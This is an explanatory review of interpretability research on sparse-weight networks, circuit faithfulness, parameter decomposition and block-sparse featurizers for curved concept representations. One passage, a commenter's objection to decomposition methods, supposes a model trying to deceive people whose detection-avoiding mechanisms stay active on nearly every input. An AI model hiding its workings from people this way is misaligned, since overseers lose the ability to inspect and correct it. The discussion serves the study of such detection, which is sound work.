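Making a network of fixed size sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the network improves this trade-off, and widening it while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same gives both smaller circuits and better predictions. But Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more data lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

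A more basic obstacle is that sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics chips are fast because they multiply large solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second this way, against about 60 trillion for everything else. Scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks, and even a chip built for them would need extra wiring to route each weight. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues don't expect the gap to close or sparse networks to reach frontier capabilities.

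They suggest studying sparse networks up to about the level of GPT-3 instead, in the hope that frontier models contain similar circuits. They also tried connecting a sparse network to an existing dense one through *bridges*, small trained maps that translate activations in both directions before every attention and MLP layer. Training penalises translation errors, as well as any difference between the dense network's predictions and those of hybrids that start in one network and finish in the other.

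A researcher can then change one understood channel in the sparse network and carry the change over to the dense one. When Gao and colleagues altered the channel for quote type on a double-quoted string, the dense network's probability of a single quote rose steeply. A similar change from "return True" to "while True" made the dense network more likely to predict a colon, though the effect was weaker. These two examples show that the bridge transfers some information, but they are far from enough to show that the networks compute in the same way.

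Deleting most of the weights in a trained network would take much less compute than sparse training. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) tried this on vision transformers. When circuits had to match their networks equally well, the circuits in four pruned networks used a slightly larger share of all nodes than those in the original, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points. Part of the difference may come from mean ablation, which harms pruned networks more. The pruned networks also kept 10% to 30% of their weights, far more than OpenAI's, so this is not a direct test of sparse training. It does show that removing weights is not enough by itself to simplify a computation.

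### The dispute over faithfulness

Gao and colleagues acknowledged that mean ablation, which freezes each node outside the circuit at its average, is an imperfect test. A stricter test, causal scrubbing, requires that the result stay the same when any of those nodes takes any value it has on normal data. In their early experiments, causal scrubbing was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

In February 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the main experiment on networks trained on simple English stories. Sparse networks again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse networks had smaller circuits. The circuits looked interpretable, but four tests suggested that they did not match what the networks were computing.

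The first test used a nonsense version of a task in which the network predicts "he" or "she" after a sentence about a named person. The researcher changed the correct answers to "is" for men and "when" for women. No network would have learned this rule from stories, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The real task took about 10 nodes at a similar loss, so the real behaviour was easier to find. But because pruning can also find a circuit for a behaviour the network doesn't have, finding one is weak evidence that the network has the behaviour.

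In the second test, an attention head focused on the person's name in the full network but spread its attention evenly over all tokens in the pruned circuit. The circuit still worked because it kept only value channels that respond to names. The third test compared what individual nodes responded to. One responded positively to male names in the full network and negatively to female names in the circuit.

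The fourth test used new inputs. The prompts had the form "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right answer is "him". If the two people always differ in gender, a circuit can succeed by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender, and the full network gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on those prompts. The researcher pruned the network 100 times using prompts with one man and one woman. Of the 77 runs that reached the target loss, many produced circuits that failed almost completely when the genders matched.

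One cause was the normalisation step before the output. Removing nodes shrinks the activations, so normalisation scales up what remains, and a few nodes can have far more influence than in the full network. Holding the scaling at its original values made the circuits much larger. This helped them generalise in a larger network but made them worse in a smaller one.

One of the developers of parameter decomposition replied that the same thing happens with their method. Someone who can freely delete nodes from a large network can choose deletions whose effects cancel, leaving a small circuit with almost any desired output. The proposed remedy was to delete random or deliberately damaging subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes, and keep a circuit only if it still works.

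The replication is strong evidence against selecting circuits by size and task loss alone, but weaker evidence against OpenAI's particular circuits, because it set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average. Zeroing them gave smaller circuits, and the researcher later suspected it had also made them less faithful. The replication also doesn't affect the bracket circuit's predictions about the full network. The main comparison is less certain, because nobody has yet shown that sparse networks still have circuits 16 times smaller when the pruning method also has to keep them faithful.

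### Reading single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether they could use one short description to specify when a single weight matters across all the network's normal inputs. They did this without choosing tasks or pruning circuits.

The researchers set each weight to zero in turn and found the tokens where the network's predictions changed most. A language model was given the passages containing those tokens and wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*". The researchers then tested each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not.

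Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only on the tokens where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.0001, the rule recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it only on the other tokens leaves an increase of 0.0009, those tokens recover 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.1, so here it is 0.9. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all tokens. The limit on tokens is needed because a rule that applied everywhere would recover the whole effect without explaining anything.

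They applied this to nonzero weights in the MLP layers of four networks. The strictest test required a weight's average score to hold up reliably across ten more text samples.

| Network | Passes on the original text | Passes on new text | Passes the strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse network | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse network from the replication | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
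| Dense network from the replication | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The gap between sparse and dense networks widened as the test became stricter. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse networks passed the strictest test. The four networks ranked in the same order when other language models wrote the rules, although the percentages changed by up to 30 points.

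Individual weights were sometimes more specific than neurons. One neuron in OpenAI's network responds to numbers in general and has nine nonzero input weights. Different weights mattered for numbers with one, two and three digits.

This result supports sparse training without relying on the disputed circuits. However, 85% of the nonzero weights in the best network failed the test. Some may have roles that depend on something a rule about nearby tokens cannot express, such as whether a phrase refers to a person, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim regard their figures as a lower bound. Also, a rule that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

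### Writing trained weights as a sum of parts

Parameter decomposition starts from an existing network. The method's developers believe that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input, even when all its weights are nonzero. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. Storing the fact may involve neurons in several layers, but a single pattern of weights, added to all the others, could implement it. Removing that pattern should change the output when the network needs the fact and leave it unchanged otherwise.

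The triangle from the toy model of superposition shows what a solution looks like. Its weight matrix has one column for each feature:

- first row: 1, −0.5, −0.5
- second row: 0, 0.87, −0.87

This matrix is the sum of three simpler ones, each with one of its columns and zeros elsewhere. If only feature A is active, the A part alone gives 1, 0 and 0, the same output as the full network. Adding half of the B part changes the second reading to −0.25, which the ReLU turns back into zero. The network therefore needs only the A part for this input, and it doesn't matter how much of the others is present. If A and B are both active, the network needs both parts.

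Singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix, would give at most two parts here because the matrix has two rows. Parameter decomposition can find three, so it can separate features in superposition.

The original method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), trains a set of components with three losses.

- *Faithfulness* penalises the squared difference between the network's weights and the sum of the components.
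- *Minimality* selects the k components that seem to matter most for an input, runs the network with only those, and penalises any change in its output.
- *Simplicity* penalises components that span more layers or more independent directions than they need.

Minimizing these losses together approximates finding a short description of the mechanisms used for each input. APD recovered the known parts of three toy networks: the toy model of superposition, a network that computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, and a version of that second network whose computations span several layers. However, each component was as large as the whole network, k had to be set nearly correctly in advance, and the method estimated importance from gradients, which are often misleading.

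Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced these steps. Their method (SPD) splits each weight matrix W into *subcomponents*, so that W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …. Each one reads a single direction v from the incoming activations and writes a single direction u. Small auxiliary networks predict how important each subcomponent is for the current input, as a number g between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by

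m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent always stays at full strength. If g is 0, it can have any strength from nothing to full.

The loss penalises large values of g, changes in the output under these random settings, and any difference between the subcomponents' sum and the original weights. A subcomponent can therefore count as unimportant only if the network works whatever strength that subcomponent is set to. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares this to Jenga, in which players pull out blocks without bringing down the tower. SPD solved all of APD's toy problems and two harder ones that APD could not solve in practice.

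*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) introduces the latest version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). Random settings of the unimportant subcomponents rarely include the most damaging combinations, so VPD also uses an optimiser to search for settings that change the output as much as possible. Training then adjusts the decomposition to withstand them.

The other change discourages subcomponents that do two unrelated jobs. VPD charges each subcomponent its total use n multiplied by log₂(1 + n). Suppose one subcomponent does two jobs, one on 7 tokens and the other on 8 different tokens. It costs 15 × log₂ 16 = 60. Two separate subcomponents would cost 7 × log₂ 8 + 8 × log₂ 9, or about 46. The simpler penalty on importance would be 15 either way, so it gives no reason to separate them. The full loss is

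β₁ × (output error under damaging settings) + β₂ × (output error under random settings) + β₃ × (importance) + β₄ × (frequency of use) + β₅ × (weights left over),

where the βs set how much each term counts.

Requiring robustness to every combination rules out decompositions that are just another lookup table. Such a decomposition could have a separate component for every training example, use only that component on its example, and reproduce every output perfectly. It would fail VPD's test because turning on the components for other examples would ruin the output.

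### Decomposing a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the table that stores token vectors. About 10,000 subcomponents were ever used, and an average token needed 205. Doubling or quadrupling the number available hardly changed the number used, whereas transcoders with larger dictionaries kept filling them with narrower latents.

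The method also worked on attention, which activation-based methods have struggled to decompose. Many models have an attention head that attends mainly to the previous token. In this model, a pair of subcomponents produced most of that behaviour across several heads, so a researcher studying one head at a time would have missed part of the mechanism. Removing the query half of the pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, and no other query subcomponent had a comparable effect.

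The clearest case for testing with damaging settings comes from the sentence "The princess lost her crown". The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A search for the few subcomponents that produce this answer when all others are switched off found six. One path carried information about the word "princess" forward, and another responded to the verb "lost". The six alone raised the probability to 0.895, which is already suspicious, since a faithful account should not do better than the model. When the optimiser could turn the other subcomponents back on in the most damaging way, the probability fell below 0.0005.

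When that optimiser was used during pruning, 150 subcomponents remained, including almost all of the six. The small circuit contained real pathways but lacked the mechanisms that suppress other answers. This matches the complaint about OpenAI's pruning method, and Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that it applies to much of the published work on circuits. The larger circuit was also incomplete, since it fell to 0.443 under damaging settings.

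They also edited the model by hand so that it would finish emoticons as surprised faces. To do this, they changed the output of a subcomponent that is active on the first characters of emoticons. The edit worked, but fine-tuning on 947 examples gave a better tradeoff between the intended change and side effects. With 10 examples, fine-tuning did better on nearby text and worse on text in general. The researchers say they picked this example because the model had subcomponents devoted to emoticons.

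### Open objections

The decomposition loses a good deal of the model's ability when only the important subcomponents are switched on. With every subcomponent on, the loss rises only from 2.71 to 2.72. With only the important ones, it is between 2.94 and 3.02, which the original model had reached after 8% to 12% of its training. Explanations based on the important subcomponents therefore describe a noticeably weaker model.

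VPD reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders trained in the usual way, for a given number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when both methods were trained on the same objective, although VPD performed better when the test differed from the training objective. In an automated check, VPD's subcomponents were about as coherent as ordinary transcoder latents, but only when importance values below 0.1 were ignored.

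Robustness is limited too. The KL divergence between the decomposed model's predictions and the original's was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging settings, and 25 after 160 steps. Some of this may be acceptable, because a powerful enough search can break even a correct decomposition by adding up tiny amounts of noise from parts that hardly matter. But Bushnaq and colleagues have no satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They need one to combine explanations of single sentences into an account of the whole model, as they hope to do.

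Their measure of simplicity is also a substitute for the real aim, because a short description of the weights in use is not necessarily a short description of the computation. A subcomponent that reads one direction and writes one direction is simple as a matrix, but its effects pass through activation functions and can combine with others in complicated ways. The circuit diagrams show how strongly one part influenced another on a given sentence, but they are not enough to run the model.

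A commenter on *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* questioned its reliance on sparsity. VPD separates mechanisms by finding tokens on which each is inactive, but the most important ones may seldom be inactive. If a model were trying to deceive people, for example, the mechanisms for avoiding detection might be active nearly all the time. One of the researchers replied that VPD had found the previous-token mechanism, which is active on almost every token. The researcher conceded that VPD would have trouble separating many mechanisms in one layer if all of them were always active. But it should in principle be able to separate two mechanisms that are active very often, unless they are always active together.

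## The case for subspaces instead of single directions

A sparse autoencoder gives each latent a single direction, and each subcomponent in parameter decomposition reads one direction and writes another. Some researchers accept the argument for sparsity but think a single direction is too small a unit, because many concepts take several numbers to describe. The usual example is the days of the week, which repeat in a cycle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found them arranged in a ring in Llama 3.1 8B. A ring lies in a plane, so representing it takes two directions instead of one.

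In this literature, a manifold is a curved, low-dimensional shape on which the activations for one concept lie. Bhalla and colleagues found other manifolds in the same model for colours, temperatures, ages and years. When they moved an activation gradually from the average position for Wednesday to the one for Thursday, the model's predictions also changed gradually, so the shape has some effect on the output.

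### Covering a circle with straight lines

If the days of the week are spaced about 51 degrees apart around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), then Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Wednesday is at (−0.22, 0.97). An SAE that can use only one latent for each day can reconstruct Monday exactly with a latent pointing at Monday. That latent's closest reconstruction of Tuesday is (0.62, 0), which is off by 0.78. Its dot product with Wednesday is negative, so the ReLU sets its activation to zero. With only one latent active at a time, the SAE needs seven latents to reconstruct every day exactly.

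Seven separate latents may be a reasonable description of the days of the week, but they leave out the order, such as Tuesday coming between Monday and Wednesday. The problem is worse for a quantity that varies continuously, such as the time of day. If N latents are evenly spaced around a unit circle and only one is active at a time, the largest error is sin(180°/N). This error is 0.43 with seven latents, and reducing it below 0.1 takes 32 latents.

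Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved a general version. If a concept varies in d dimensions and fewer than d latents can be active for it, the number of latents needed is at least a constant times

(t/ε)^((d − k)/k),

where k is the number that can be active, t is the length of the activation and ε is the largest error allowed. With one active latent, halving the error doubles this bound for a circle and quadruples it for a sphere. Researchers call the result feature splitting: one concept ends up spread over many latents, each covering a small part of it.

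Allowing more active latents removes the need to split. Four latents, pointing both ways along the two axes, can rebuild every day of the week with at most two active. But Dalili and Mahdavi proved that an L1 penalty favours splitting even then. Tuesday is an example, using the SAE loss from before (squared error plus λ times the L1 norm) with λ = 0.2.

1. The penalty shrinks each active latent by λ/2, so the strengths are 0.52 and 0.68 instead of 0.62 and 0.78. The squared error is 0.02 and the penalty is 0.24, for a total of 0.26.
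2. The leftover error is (0.1, 0.1), and its dot product with the direction of Tuesday is 0.14.
3. Adding a Tuesday latent at a small strength s lowers the squared error by about 2 × 0.14 × s, or 0.28s, and raises the penalty by only 0.2s. The loss therefore falls.
4. If the Tuesday latent takes over completely, at strength 0.9, the squared error is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.18. The total is now 0.19.

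The same argument works for any extra direction in the plane that doesn't lie along an axis. Adding redundant latents lowers the average loss even when the dictionary can already reconstruct every input. The proof assumes that the concept's values are spread evenly over a circle or sphere and that each input gets its best possible code. It also covers only L1, so it does not show that TopK SAEs have to split concepts.

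### How trained autoencoders handle curves

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In *shattering*, each latent covers its own region and rarely fires with the others, like the seven day-of-the-week latents. In *compact capture*, the same few latents fire for every point and together span the whole shape. In *dilution*, the latents overlap, and no small group is enough to represent the manifold. For example, one latent might cover the weekend, another midweek and another Monday.

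On synthetic data made by adding up known shapes, the SAE captured the shapes best when about four latents could be active, which matched the sparsity used to build the data. With fewer, it shattered the shapes, and with more, it diluted them.

They then trained five kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, including TopK and Matryoshka designs, and found dilution, meaning that adding latents kept improving the reconstruction of a manifold long after their number exceeded its dimension. To represent calendar years, most of the SAEs used some latents for the decade and others for the last digit, which fired every ten years. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives a temperature example, in which a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" covers one end of the curve and another for extreme heat covers the other end. Both labels are right, but neither shows that the latents belong to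 the same temperature scale.

A manifold split across several latents can sometimes be recovered by grouping those latents. Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents by which ones tended to fire together or to exclude each other, after adjusting for how often each fired. This recovered known manifolds and found a new one representing degrees of measurement error in scientific text. Grouping latents by the similarity of their directions failed. They consider even the successful method a workaround, because many latents respond to parts of several concepts.

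### From curved concepts to sparse blocks

The alternative is to build the assumption about manifolds into the dictionary. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, assume that an activation x is a sum of points, one from each of a few manifolds:

x = m₁ + m₂ + … + noise.

For a sentence about a Tuesday in winter, one term might be a point on the weekday ring and another a point on the temperature curve. Describing the activation x means finding which manifolds are present and its position on each. Only a few manifolds should be present, but there is no reason to prefer one position to another. An ordinary sparsity penalty depends on position as well as the number of manifolds, because Tuesday needs two non-zero coordinates on the axes above and Monday needs only one.

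Fel and colleagues derive a better penalty from probability.

1. Assume each manifold lies in a flat subspace with a small number of dimensions, b. The weekday ring has b = 2. A *block* is a set of b directions that span the subspace, and its code is a list of b coordinates.
2. Assume each block is active with a small probability p, independently of the others. If it is active, every position within a ball of volume V is equally likely.
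3. The log-probability of a code then gets log(1 − p) from every inactive block and log p − log V from every active one. The second amount is the same wherever the point is.
4. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², the log-probability of x given the code is −‖x − x̂‖²/2σ² plus a constant, where x̂ is the reconstruction.
5. Adding these up and multiplying by −σ² shows that the most probable code is the one that minimises

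½‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active blocks), with λ = σ² log(V(1 − p)/p).

The penalty applies when a block is active and stays the same wherever the activation lies inside the block. It is larger for blocks with more dimensions. With p = 0.01, σ² = 0.01 and a ball of radius 2, the penalty for an active block is 0.060 if it has one dimension, 0.071 if it has two and 0.081 if it has three. An extra dimension is worthwhile only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it increases the penalty.

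Block sparsity picks out a subspace but not meaningful axes within it, because the method uses only a block's length to decide whether the block is active. The vectors (5, 0) and (3, 4) from the earlier rotation example have different L1 norms, but both have length 5, so rotating one into the other doesn't change whether the block is active. To interpret a block, Fel and colleagues find the directions in which its contributions vary most.

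### Three block-sparse featurizers

Finding the exact minimum is intractable in general, so Fel and colleagues built three approximations, which they call block-sparse featurizers (BSFs). A featurizer is any model that breaks activations down into features. All three BSFs reconstruct the activation by summing the contributions of the active blocks.

- The *vanilla* BSF has a separate encoder and decoder, like an SAE. It keeps the k blocks with the longest codes and sets the others to zero.
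- The *Grassmannian* BSF selects blocks in the same way but makes the directions within each block perpendicular and of length 1. Its encoder reuses the decoder's directions, up to a single learned scale.
- The *Group Lasso* BSF shortens every block's code by a learned threshold and drops those that reach zero. With a threshold of 1, the code (3, 4) becomes (2.4, 3.2). Its training loss also penalises the sum of the blocks' lengths.

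None of them applies a ReLU to the coordinates. A ReLU would move Thursday from (−0.90, 0.43) to (0, 0.43), which points between Tuesday and Wednesday. In two dimensions, it would leave only a quarter of the plane usable. Fel and colleagues removed the rectifier from SMixAE, another method with multi-dimensional units, and chose its blocks separately for each input. Together, these changes raised its score on the toy test below from 0.71 to 0.85, though the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

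### Tests with known answers

The toy test uses 128 made-up concepts in 128 dimensions. Half are straight lines and half are curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. Each activation is the sum of four concepts. Fel and colleagues matched each concept to the block whose firing best predicted its presence, then measured how much of the variance in the concept's contribution that block reconstructed.

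The three BSFs scored between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the 0.99 reached by a method given the true subspaces. A TopK SAE scored about 0.53, even though it could use as many of its best latents for each concept as the concept had dimensions.

This confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold. The data are noiseless sums of shapes in small flat subspaces, and Fel and colleagues reported each featurizer at its best settings. They present the sum of manifolds as a hypothesis about real networks.

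*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) reports a similar test of the Grassmannian version, using one main set of settings. The BSF scored 0.77, while an SAE with the same number of parameters scored 0.36. Grouping the SAE's latents after training raised its score to 0.65. When some concepts tended to occur together, the grouped SAE's score fell to 0.59 and the BSF's stayed at 0.77.

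The blocks also split concepts, usually in two. The two halves were nearly perpendicular, so each block covered different dimensions of the same shape. Providing exactly 128 blocks for 128 concepts didn't prevent this. Each concept ended up in a single block in at least one of ten training runs, so one block can hold any of the shapes, and the splits come from training. Dalili and Mahdavi had proved that the best solution under their own block-based objective puts a concept in a single block, but their proof only covers a concept that occurs alone.

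Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the splitting by making overlapping blocks compete. If two blocks cover similar directions, only the stronger one can be active for a given input, and a block that is repeatedly stronger eventually excludes the other permanently. The share of manifolds recovered well rose from 0.77 to 0.90.

Choosing the block size is harder. All blocks in a BSF have the same number of dimensions, and a block that is too large can hold several unrelated concepts because the penalty does not apply inside it. Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three straight-line concepts sharing one three-dimensional block. They tried mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions, but all four selection rules they tested failed. With the simplest rule, the large blocks tended to have longer codes and so made up most of the blocks selected. Dalili and Mahdavi add a penalty that shrinks unneeded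 dimensions. In their synthetic test, it cut the effective dimension of blocks for one-dimensional concepts from 7.1 to 4.2, still far from 1.

### Blocks in vision models

Fel and colleagues compared description lengths on a real network, DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels. They counted the bits needed to identify the active blocks, state their coordinates, correct the remaining error and store the dictionary. Blocks save the most bits on identifying what is active. Identifying 24 active latents out of 12,288 takes about 247 bits, but if the same directions are grouped into 4,096 blocks of three, identifying 8 active blocks takes about 81.

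Fel and colleagues made the comparison at a level of error that hardly affected image classification or segmentation. The Grassmannian BSF needed fewer bits than a dictionary of single directions at every width and sparsity tested, and did best with blocks of two to four dimensions. The vanilla BSF's best block size was between one and three, so in some settings single directions did as well as larger blocks. The differences between neighbouring sizes were small, and Fel and colleagues trust the overall trend more than any exact number. Bricken and colleagues also found with SAEs that a shorter description isn't always interpretable.

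They then gave each block up to 16 dimensions and measured how many it used. The average *stable rank*, which is 1 when all the variation lies along one direction and rises as the variation spreads out, settled near three. The claim that most visual concepts have two to four dimensions is based on this result, but it depends on the measure, because stable rank gives little weight to weaker directions. By another measure, effective rank, the vanilla and Grassmannian blocks used roughly 10 of their 16 dimensions. Both results are evidence against one dimension per concept, but the estimate of three is less certain.

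The curve neurons in InceptionV1 each respond to a particular range of angles. SAE latents fill in angles that the neurons miss, but they too cover one slice each. Fel and colleagues found a single block that was active at every angle. As they rotated a synthetic curve through 360 degrees, the block's contribution traced a closed loop made up mainly of three frequencies:

| Frequency | Share of variance | Repeats after a rotation of |
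|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 360° |
| 2 | 18% | 180° |
| 3 | 12% | 120° |

The second frequency explains an earlier puzzling finding that some curve neurons respond equally to curves 180 degrees apart. The higher frequencies are very unlikely to be artefacts, because random noise of matching strength put only about 0.04% of the variance into each of them. The pattern closely resembles the circles for modular addition, but it appears in a network trained on photographs. It shows that the neurons and latents are parts of one continuous pattern. Testing whether later layers use that pattern as a unit would require an intervention on the block.

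Fel and colleagues intervened on the image generator SDXL, and moving through a block for pretzels produced pretzels of different shapes. In DINOv3, they found a block whose activity followed the amount of sunlight on twelve different rendered objects as the sun moved. They knew the true lighting in every image, so this is stronger evidence than a collection of similar-looking pictures.

Other researchers have had more trouble getting one block per concept. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained BSFs on DINOv3 and CLIP and found that most concepts were split across blocks, so they had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) used human labels for objects to gather each concept into one block. Language models judged that the image regions that most activated a block shared a specific meaning in 93% of the pairs checked, compared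 with 68% for a vanilla BSF trained with the same labels but without GGF's starting point and adaptive weighting. The improvement partly carried over to objects left out of the labelled training. But GGF needs labels, so it loses some of the appeal of an unsupervised dictionary.

### Evidence from language models

The most detailed test on language comes from Dalili and Mahdavi, whose subspace-aware SAE (SASA) also selects whole blocks. On GPT-2 Small, they compared 4,096 blocks of six dimensions with three other kinds of SAE that had the same total number of directions. For each of ten families of words, such as weekdays, they picked the block that best detected the family and tried to predict the exact word from the block's coordinates. The predictions were correct 86.2% of the time on average, compared with 68.9% for the best of the three other SAEs using up to six latents. SASA also had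 less absorption.

It also did worse than the SAEs on two measures. Substituting the reconstruction for the real activation preserved 98.7% of GPT-2's performance, compared with at least 99.6% for the SAEs. Predictions of when a block would be active, based on written explanations, were correct 83.2% of the time, compared with 86.3% to 88.4% for latents. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that a block with several related values is harder to sum up in one description. For example, one block in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, which could be considered one concept or four.

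In Mistral 7B, removing the weekday block's subspace from the activation lowered the probability of a weekday name from 90% to 45% on prompts that called for one. Removing comparable subspaces left it at 88% or more, so the model uses information in the weekday subspace. Another block held the months in a ring in calendar order, but the ring consists of averages, and *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) points out that a neat curve of averages does not show that individual tokens lie close to it. The months also activated more than one block. Among the eight blocks that responded most to month names, two supplied 67% of the activity.

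Earlier experiments on the weekday circle have a similar gap. Copying only the circular part of an activation from one prompt to another reproduced most of the effect of copying the whole layer. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), this shows that the circle carries enough information for the task but not that the model computes with it. The same review describes a counting task as a case where a language model does manipulate a curved manifold.

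There are few results since July 2026. In July, the Hugging Face user asher577 released *bsf_070926*, a vanilla BSF for the language model Qwen3-8B with 4,096 blocks of 64 dimensions. It explained 86.5% of the variance, but only 362 blocks were ever used, and about eight always-active blocks accounted for roughly half of the total activity. Written explanations scored about 0.7. This is one training run with very large blocks, so it is weak evidence of what better settings could achieve. In October, *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) reported that BSFs described the internals of robot-control models better than single directions did, including features for language and task progress.

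Fel and colleagues doubt that their method will transfer directly to language. They suspect that plain block sparsity suits text and video as poorly as an SAE suits a curved manifold. One reason is that a language model builds up its representations over a sequence of tokens, while a BSF, like a standard SAE, encodes each activation separately. *Priors in Time* (2025) argues that tools for reading these representations need assumptions that fit the way they develop over the sequence.

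## The case that ordinary networks are already legible

Sparse dictionaries, sparse weights and block-sparse featurizers all respond to the same problem, which is that individual neurons seem to mix unrelated things. Some researchers now think this problem was always less severe than it appeared. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread their early evidence. If he is right, the neurons in trained networks are already meaningful units, and researchers can study them without adding sparsity or training a second model.

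### Rereading InceptionV1

The most famous example of a polysemantic neuron is in the image classifier InceptionV1 and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that cats and cars share, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). If so, the neuron detects a single feature, and researchers mislabeled it by naming it after the objects in the pictures.

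Cammarata also withdraws one of his own findings. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of those neurons, much as the triangle stores three features in two dimensions. But storing a feature this way is useful only if a later neuron reads the combination, and Cammarata says none does. He knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

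The last layer of InceptionV1 was the hardest part of the network to interpret, and early researchers could make sense of almost none of its neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, which had been designed to help deep layers learn. He kept the size and training data the same, but 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. He attributes the original difficulty to design problems that overloaded the later layers and to weak tools that made those layers look even harder to interpret than they were.

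He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition predicts that a network with too few neurons will store unrelated features together. The small networks instead had coarser neurons, such as one that responded to many kinds of car. In larger networks, separate neurons responded to specific kinds of car.

The retraining is good evidence that a lot of the disorder came from the architecture. It is weaker evidence about language models, because InceptionV1 only sorts photographs into about 1,000 categories and its last layer has 1,024 channels. A network with about one channel per category has little need for superposition. The smaller versions partly address this concern, since they stayed legible with fewer neurons.

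Other studies of image classifiers give less support to interpreting single neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used SAEs to find curve detectors that were not apparent from single neurons, and to split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. The curve neurons may each capture part of one continuous pattern, as the work on block-sparse featurizers suggests. In AlexNet, an older classifier, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Cammarata could attribute this to AlexNet's age, but testing that would require the same kind of retraining experiment.

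### Recursive generalization

Many neurons in better-designed networks still respond to things that look unrelated. Cammarata's main explanation is *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron develops new meanings from its existing ones. For example, one neuron first responded to the letters "iy", later to "diy" as well, and eventually to "do it yourself", a phrase in which those two letters never appear together. These triggers seem to have nothing in common to someone who sees only the finished neuron, but observing it during training would reveal the two small steps that connect them.

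Under superposition, features share a neuron because they rarely interfere, so you can infer almost nothing about a neuron's other meanings from one of them. Recursive generalization differs in that each new meaning is close to an earlier one. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, which still produces messy deep layers. He followed the least legible neurons he could find and saw them spreading into neighbouring concepts.

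It matters that he watched this happen, because a long enough chain of associations can link almost any two ideas after the fact. Recursive generalization also isn't the only alternative to superposition. Bricken and colleagues showed, using an example with one on-off neuron and four features, that a mixed neuron can reduce next-token prediction loss even if the features are unrelated.

### Two poles per neuron

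Cammarata's estimates for language models count *poles* instead of whole neurons. Most recent language models use gated neurons, which compute two numbers from the residual stream, a gate g and a value u, and combine them as

activation = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g/(1 + e^(−g)).

When g = 4, SiLU(g) is about 3.93, so the gate is open. Multiplying by u = 2 gives an activation of about 7.9, and multiplying by u = −2 gives about −7.9. When g = −4, SiLU(g) is about −0.07, so the activation is close to zero for either value of u. The neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector w to the residual stream, so it can push strongly in the direction of w or in the opposite direction, and each sign of the activation is a pole.

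Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters. Earlier results were far worse. The median score in Bricken and colleagues' ratings was 0, and in 2023 a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

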